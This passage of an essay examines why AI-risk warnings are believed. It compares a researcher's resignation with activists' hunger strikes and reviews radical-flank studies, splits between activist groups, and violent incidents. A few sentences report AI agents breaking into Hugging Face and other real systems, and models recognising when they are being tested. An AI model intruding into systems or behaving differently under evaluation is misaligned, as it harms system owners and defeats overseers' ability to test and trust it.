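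However, Coxon's own words also set a standard for him. Anyone who calls their shares blood money and keeps them because they like money invites ridicule, whether or not they have given up other shares before. A single case can't separate the two explanations, but researchers could do so by describing two people who keep the same OpenAI shares and defend them in the same words, only one of whom has already forfeited shares elsewhere.

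Tara Singh broke his word when he abandoned a fast to the death. Coxon had never promised to give up his OpenAI shares, but people still mocked him for falling short of a standard he accepted.

Whether the OpenAI shares make his warning less believable depends on how an observer thinks warnings affect the value of AI companies. People who think talk of extinction is marketing could still doubt him despite his lost Anthropic shares, because he could gain from raising OpenAI's valuation. But if warnings lead to regulation that lowers the value of AI companies, he was putting his own investment at risk, which is a reason to think him sincere.

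Someone can be very frightened that AI will kill everyone and still want money. If they put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent, to take an invented figure, they still have a 70 per cent chance of needing their savings. Doubting their fear because they care about money would be fair only if they were certain of extinction. Reich's question was mainly about whether Coxon lived up to his own values, and Coxon could fall short of them and still be right about the danger.

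Coxon's reluctance may even suggest good judgement. He told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic, that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. A zealot would be unlikely to volunteer any of that. He also judged a sacrifice by its results when he asked whether a donation would change anything. The talk gave the audience more evidence that Coxon could weigh costs and reconsider a decision, though his doubts were about how to respond to the danger, not how great it was.

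It is harder to tell whether Coxon made his pledge from conviction or because people were laughing at him. The pledge also costs him nothing until he sells the shares, and he has not disclosed how many he holds. OpenAI is expected to go public in 2027. If he transferred the shares irrevocably to named organisations, he would remove most of the doubt about whether he meant it.

Even then, people who suspect a plot might object to the recipients. They could accuse him of funding his own side, because organisations concerned with AI safety helped to spread his warning and he told AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit. A gift to an unrelated charity would avoid that accusation, but it would not reduce the danger he was warning about.

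### An easier sacrifice to understand

Daniel Kokotajlo faced a simpler choice when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put at risk shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. Onlookers could see the most he stood to lose and that he was risking it to stay free to criticise the company.

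Coxon, by contrast, could have given the same warning two months later, after collecting his first shares. His loss suggests that he was in a hurry or cared little about the shares, but he didn't have to lose them to speak out.

### Five differences

Coxon and Kokotajlo differ from the hunger strikers on at least five points besides how much they suffered or lost.

| | Researchers who resigned | Hunger strikers |
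|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Both had worked inside a leading AI company | None appears to have done so |
| Professional standing | Coxon had contributed to GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model | Trazzi had done AI safety research; Reichstadter was a habitual protester |
| Kind of cost | Mostly money and career, given up or put at risk in one decision | Hunger and danger to health, growing each day until the striker stops |
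| Ease of explaining the choice | They would not help with, or keep quiet about, something they thought dangerous | They had to explain how going hungry could change what a company does |
| Demand | Coxon first asked for coordination and later for a ban on recursive self-improvement | From a meeting or a conditional promise to a complete halt |

The researchers who resigned had more private knowledge than the hunger strikers, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Coxon says he is not a whistleblower, because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. But he did tell Mills that models recognising when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An outsider could have read that models sometimes do this, but could not have said from experience how often.

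In the signalling model, an observer who sees one researcher resign should also ask why so many equally informed colleagues stayed. But Hubinger's reply shows that he shares the fear and still works at Anthropic, so an observer can't assume that the people who stay think the work is safe.

Some of the hunger strikers also had a background in AI. Trazzi had worked in the field for three years, and Sheremet had studied for a master's degree in AI in Amsterdam but dropped out before finishing his thesis, Dazed reported. Sheremet said he had realised that the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, not a technical one. Coxon made a similar point in November, when he told AFP that AI had become a political problem. But of the two, only Coxon had built frontier models, and a stranger deciding whom to believe would probably give that a lot of weight.

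Resigning is also easier to explain than fasting. Most people can imagine leaving a job because they object to what the employer is doing, even if no one tells them how leaving will help, but a hunger striker has to explain how fasting will help. Resigning can still be a mistake. Coxon's doubts at Stanford are the standard objection, that a worried researcher may do more good inside the company.

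Coxon's demands moved closer to those of the strikers. In September he asked for AI companies to coordinate, and suggested that this might require them to temporarily stop improving their models. On 19 November he and Kokotajlo joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that he wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other companies for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. Callender began his fast for a similar goal four days after the protest.

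By November, Coxon had also lost part of his original advantage, because anybody could predict what he would say at a protest. In September, few people could have guessed that a pretraining researcher would say such things.

### Why the size of the sacrifice can't explain the difference

Amodei never met Reichstadter during his 30-day fast, yet he responded publicly to Coxon within days. Coxon's status as a former employee, more moderate demand or 115 million views could equally explain the difference, so it does not by itself show that the fast was too extreme.

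The two men also spoke to different audiences, because a year had passed. In September 2025 Reichstadter was asking passers-by to imagine AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. By the time Coxon resigned, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in the same week as his warning Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own models breaking into real systems. A hunger strike that began on 8 September 2026 might have been received much better than one in 2025.

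Other resignations show that sacrifice alone explains little about who gets an audience. Joe Benton, who had been on the same Mathematical Olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and later wrote that humanity might not survive the companies' race. Hindustan Times gives him a few lines in its profile of Coxon, and credits Coxon with starting the worldwide alarm. The two men left Anthropic within weeks of each other, so resigning was clearly not enough to produce Coxon's audience. Geoffrey Hinton's fame as an AI warner did not depend on forfeiting shares, and his scientific standing is a more likely reason for it.

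A fairer comparison would need people who combine these features differently, such as a senior researcher who resigns and then fasts, or a campaigner with no inside knowledge who gives away a fortune. Reichstadter's fast at San Francisco City Hall was in September 2026, the same month as Coxon's resignation, so comparing how they were received would remove the difference in timing, but not the differences in private knowledge, standing or target.

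### What PauseAI's sign-ups measure

PauseAI's sign-ups began rising before Coxon resigned, according to the Guardian. After the Hugging Face incident they doubled to about 100 a week, and they reached 681 in the week of his warning. Formosa Deportiva reposted the Guardian report, and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* summarised it in Croatian.

That is nearly seven times the earlier rate, and Coxon probably deserves some of the credit. But people who came to PauseAI's protests that week may have signed up on the spot, and news of Anthropic's fourth incident may have brought in others. The heads of rival AI companies also called for a slower pace within days of the resignation. Coxon deserves partial credit for the volunteers they inspired only if he prompted the executives to speak.

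People often join for several reasons at once. The Guardian's reporter met Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had recently taken direct action for the first time with Pull the Plug, another campaign group. She had become increasingly alarmed over the summer, first by the attack on Hugging Face and then by Coxon's resignation, and nobody could say how much each contributed to her decision.

The reports on the hunger strikes give no comparable sign-up figures, and such figures might not be very informative. Mint put the views of Coxon's post at more than 125 million. Even if he brought in all 581 volunteers above the earlier rate, that is fewer than five per million views. At the same rate, a hunger strike with two million views would produce fewer than ten extra volunteers, which PauseAI could easily mistake for ordinary weekly variation. A strike could therefore be as persuasive per viewer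 as Coxon's post without noticeably raising sign-ups.

Protest turnout is no better as a substitute, because people march for many reasons. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd at a march past AI companies' offices in London that they had different concerns, including labour, democracy and art.

Fournes told the Guardian that many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give far more of their time to the cause, which they already believed in. To find out whether Coxon had won the public's trust, pollsters would have needed to question a representative sample before and after his resignation, including people who would never volunteer. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, found leafleting outside a London underground station easier than ever that autumn. But the people who stopped to talk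 to him were worried about cognitive decline in schools and sloppy work in offices, and those who mentioned AI killing everyone were mostly younger.

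## Whether one warner's reputation for zealotry spreads to others

Jacob Coxon and Guido Reichstadter both protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026. Someone who saw the news that evening might have thought Coxon sensible compared with Reichstadter, who had once starved himself for a month, or might have decided that all the protesters were fanatics.

### Contrast and contamination

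Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Moderate groups may gain support because they look more reasonable beside it, which psychologists call a contrast effect. But people may also judge the moderates by what the radicals do, and then the radicals' reputation spreads to the moderates.

In the signalling model, it can be rational to trust one warner less because others are zealots. An observer has to estimate what share of AI warners are zealots, and probably does so from the ones in the news. In the worked example, an observer who thought 1 person in 50 was a zealot went from 30 to 78 per cent belief after a researcher made a personal sacrifice by resigning. If news of violent activists raised that estimate to 1 in 2, the same resignation would raise the observer's belief only to 35 per cent.

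Whether it is fair to judge other warners by one warner's zealotry depends on whom the observer groups together. If a violent stranger has posted in a campaign group's forum, an observer can learn a little about the people that forum attracts, and almost nothing about researchers at Anthropic.

### Experiments with two groups

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested which effect is stronger. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches. Others read that it blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, and that some of its activists advocated violence against farmers. The first group's aims also varied, from better conditions on farms to a complete end to the use of animals. Everyone then read the same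 description of the second group, which only demonstrated peacefully.

Participants supported the peaceful group slightly more if they had just read about radical tactics (5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01). They also identified with it more and thought its tactics were less radical. A preregistered experiment with 1,656 people found the same pattern for climate groups. This time the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the peaceful group was 73 out of 100 among people who had read about these tactics, compared with 69 otherwise.

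Radical aims had little effect, and the researchers suspect this is because people outside a movement learn more from what activists do than from their mission statements. If so, Stop AI's blockades do more to make other campaigns look moderate than its demand for a permanent global ban on superintelligence does.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about 0.95 points and raised support for the peaceful group by only 0.24. Activists who hope to help moderates by looking extreme therefore need the moderates to reach far more people than the radicals do, or to make much better use of the support.

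In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two similar experiments with less consistent results. In the British one, 485 people read about two groups campaigning against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food. One group, PlanetVeg, was peaceful. When the other harassed people and injured a security guard, average support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 out of 7, compared with 3.36 when both were peaceful. This gain of half a standard deviation was several times larger than in the American experiments by Simpson and colleagues. But participants also rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent, at 2.32 compared with 2.08. The other group's reputation may have spread slightly to PlanetVeg, though this evidently didn't stop participants supporting it.

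The American experiment, with 455 people, was about fracking. The presence of a violent group did not produce a statistically significant increase in support for the peaceful group overall, although people who already sympathised with environmental causes did support it more. The effect on the violent group was clearer. Support for it averaged 1.91 when participants could compare it with a peaceful group and 2.70 when both groups were violent.

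Dasch and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. The American article said that the groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. Participants who read about the split may have found it harder to give the peaceful group credit for being different. The country, the issue and the acts of violence also differed, so this is only a guess. If it is right, PauseAI may have the same problem, because Stop AI's founders came from it.

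The radicals in all four experiments harmed or threatened other people or their property. Nobody has tested a radical flank that harms only itself. If contrast works by making moderates look less radical, a hunger striker could do the same for a researcher who resigns, provided people see the fast as radical. But the experiments measured support and identification, not whether participants believed what the groups said.

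### The motorway protests

Evidence from a real campaign also favours contrast. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed the same 1,415 members of the public before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation, and to identify with it more. Blocking a motorway is non-violent, so the survey is a better guide to Stop AI's sit-ins than experiments about people throwing stones.

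However, the researchers could not control who heard about the protests. People who followed the news closely that fortnight may have learned about Just Stop Oil and warmed to environmental groups for some other reason. The United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, and the researchers attributed most of a rise in support for climate policies to it. Some respondents may also have claimed to know the radicals and like the moderates because they wanted to seem well informed about the environment.

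### Telling the groups apart

Contrast can happen only if observers know that there are two groups and that they behave differently. The experimenters made sure of this by naming each group, describing it separately, and then quizzing participants on what they had read. The M25 researchers' questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, also introduced both organisations to respondents. Readers of news reports rarely get this much help telling groups apart.

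Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. If weeks had passed, participants might have carried a vague bad impression from the radical group to the moderate one. The researchers also expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, and possibly turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same. Moderates might gain more by publicly breaking with the radicals, but the experiments did not test that either.

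PauseAI and Stop AI start at a disadvantage here because most people have probably never heard of either group, and their names differ by only one word. Many British people, by contrast, knew Friends of the Earth long before protesters blocked the M25.

### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI, which forbids civil disobedience because it involves breaking the law. Both men wanted to use it, and they founded Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

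That break was clear, but Stop AI's membership is much harder to work out. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while the group says it removed him that year. If Morgan's date is right, he left before he began his fast outside Anthropic. Yet KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) listed a 30-day hunger strike among Stop AI's direct actions. The following year, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* called him arguably the most radical activist currently affiliated with the group. Casual readers probably can't tell whether he is a member when local reporters disagree about it.

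Respected researchers have also chosen to associate with Stop AI. On 22 February 2025 Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, and other members padlocked a chain across OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police offered to let them continue on the public pavement nearby, but they refused. Kaufmyn argued in court that she had acted to prevent a greater harm, but a jury rejected this defence and convicted her in June 2026. In August, aged 69, she began a seven-day jail sentence. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her, and cautions that researchers who share her concerns do not necessarily endorse her tactics.

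By testifying, Russell could lend Kaufmyn some of his standing, or lose some himself if people took him for a supporter of blockades. The verdict doesn't show which happened, because jurors could have accepted everything he said about AI and still thought she should have moved to the pavement.

### Threats and the attack on Sam Altman

Kirchner's case involves alleged violence, not sacrifice. In late 2025 Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, moved the group away from talking only about extinction, and Kirchner objected. During the dispute, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall and reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Callers then told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and the company told employees to shelter in place. According to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, his friends warned the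 police, and one recalled him saying it was too late for non-violence.

Kirchner disappeared, so these accounts all come from other people, and none describes him attacking anyone at OpenAI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. It also said that the incident had raised questions about the risks of building an activist movement around AI safety at all, a concern that extends well beyond Kirchner.

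Five months later, someone attacked Altman's home. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Goldman sets out his links with three organisations:

| Organisation | Link with the suspect | The organisation's reply |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | He joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. One, from December 2025, said it was "time to actually act" | He was never a member, and none of the messages explicitly called for violence |
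| PauseAI US | No direct link reported | The chat server is separate from its own organising channels, and he had no official role |
| Stop AI | He joined its public online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned | He was never a member. The forum told him yes, and he stopped posting |

The suspect had used both groups' online spaces, but Goldman's report contains no evidence that either group recruited him, encouraged him or knew of a plan. Most of the reassuring details come from the groups themselves, which had good reason to play down the connection. Anyone can join a public forum, though, and people may seek out forums like these because they are already frightened.

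Kirchner's link with Stop AI is far stronger, because he co-founded it. An observer who knows about him has some reason to worry about who else the group might attract. His case has much less bearing on PauseAI, which had already expelled him, and none on whether AI is dangerous.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that constant talk of imminent extinction can still radicalise anxious young people. If she is right, the problem extends beyond guilt by association to scientists who give the same warning politely. But a true warning could have the same effect, so her argument doesn't show that the warning is false.

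Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguished more firmly between people who want to destroy technology and people who want to regulate or pause it. He thought ignoring their concerns could itself feed resentment and, in a few cases, extreme behaviour. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued similarly that non-violent organising gives people an alternative to violence. Both claims are hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks a campaign group prevented.

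When the attack happened, Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, she faced questions about a man she says had little to do with her group. In the experiments, by contrast, participants read a full description of the moderates' peaceful work right after reading about the radicals. Elmore got the publicity that a radical flank can bring, but much of it was about whether PauseAI shared the blame.

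### The protests of 19 November 2026

Anthropic's first day on the stock market brought several kinds of protester to its headquarters. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes two rallies. Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke at one against recursive self-improvement. At noon, Stop AI's members sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested and cited four of them at the building owner's request. Reichstadter, speaking through a megaphone, called the sit-in the first step towards mass collective action.

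Other reports make the rallies harder to tell apart. IBTimes UK names Stop AI but, after quoting Coxon and Kokotajlo at length, describes the group's blockade as a later escalation of "the demonstrations". A reader could easily conclude that a protest led by former researchers had turned into a blockade. Africanews' *US* mentions only crowds with placards calling for human control of AI, without mentioning the blockade or naming any group. Its readers therefore saw no radicals who could make the researchers seem moderate by contrast or damage their reputation by association.

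UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, a summary of a Guardian report, mentions two groups in San Francisco, but for New York it mentions only the arrests. Police made those arrests at a separate protest at the Nasdaq exchange, where protesters' main worries included pensions, jobs and the power of billionaires. Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* quotes one of the people arrested there demanding a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout for big technology companies. Someone who remembers only that police arrested people protesting against Anthropic could attribute the arrests to economic campaigners, Stop AI or Coxon.

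Some individuals are hard to classify, even for an attentive reader. Reichstadter has fasted alone, joined a lawful march in March 2026 and addressed an unlawful sit-in in November. David Krueger, an AI researcher, runs a non-profit called Evitable, which Sizemore described to Gazetteer SF as loosely affiliated with Stop AI. Krueger spoke at Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, but in November IBTimes UK identified him only as the head of an organisation that raises awareness of AI risk. The experiments presented participants with two groups that had no members in common, whereas some people in AI protest move between moderate and radical groups. A moderate group that wants to look distinct may therefore need to do more than publish a policy against law-breaking.

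### Whether people separate self-sacrifice from violence

News coverage often puts hunger strikers, who risk their own lives, in the same story as arsonists, who risk other people's. Goldman's article about the attack on Altman's home mentions Reichstadter's hunger strike and his climb up a bridge as part of a long history of civil disobedience. She doesn't call either act violent, and she reports the groups' denials fully, but readers still learned about his fast because they were reading about a firebombing.

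KALW's list put the fast beside protests aimed at AI companies. Omni instead grouped unrelated violent incidents under a headline saying that activists are turning to violence. Besides Kirchner and the attack on Altman's home, it included an unidentified gunman who fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note reading "no data centres". It also said that the most radical activists seize on Geoffrey Hinton's scenarios of human extinction. Hinton has threatened nobody, but readers of the article encounter his warning as something that extremists believe.

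These articles show that journalists mention self-sacrifice, disruption and violence together, but they don't show that readers confuse the three. Readers can make distinctions that are missing from a headline. But people who judged the trolley dilemma as outside observers showed no clear preference for self-sacrifice over sacrificing someone else, so hunger strikers can't count on much credit for harming only themselves.

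A study could test this by having people read about an activist who has fasted, blocked a door, thrown a firebomb or done nothing unusual, and then rate the judgement of an AI researcher who has resigned. Half of the participants would learn that the activist belonged to a group the researcher supports, and half that the activist and researcher had no connection. If the firebomb lowered trust in the researcher and the fast did not, people would be separating violence from self-sacrifice. If both acts lowered trust only when the researcher supported the activist's group, moderates would have good reason to keep their distance from hunger strikers as well as from violent activists. The contrast effects that Simpson and colleagues found were only about 0.14 of a standard deviation, and detecting an effect that small would take about 800 people for each version of the story.
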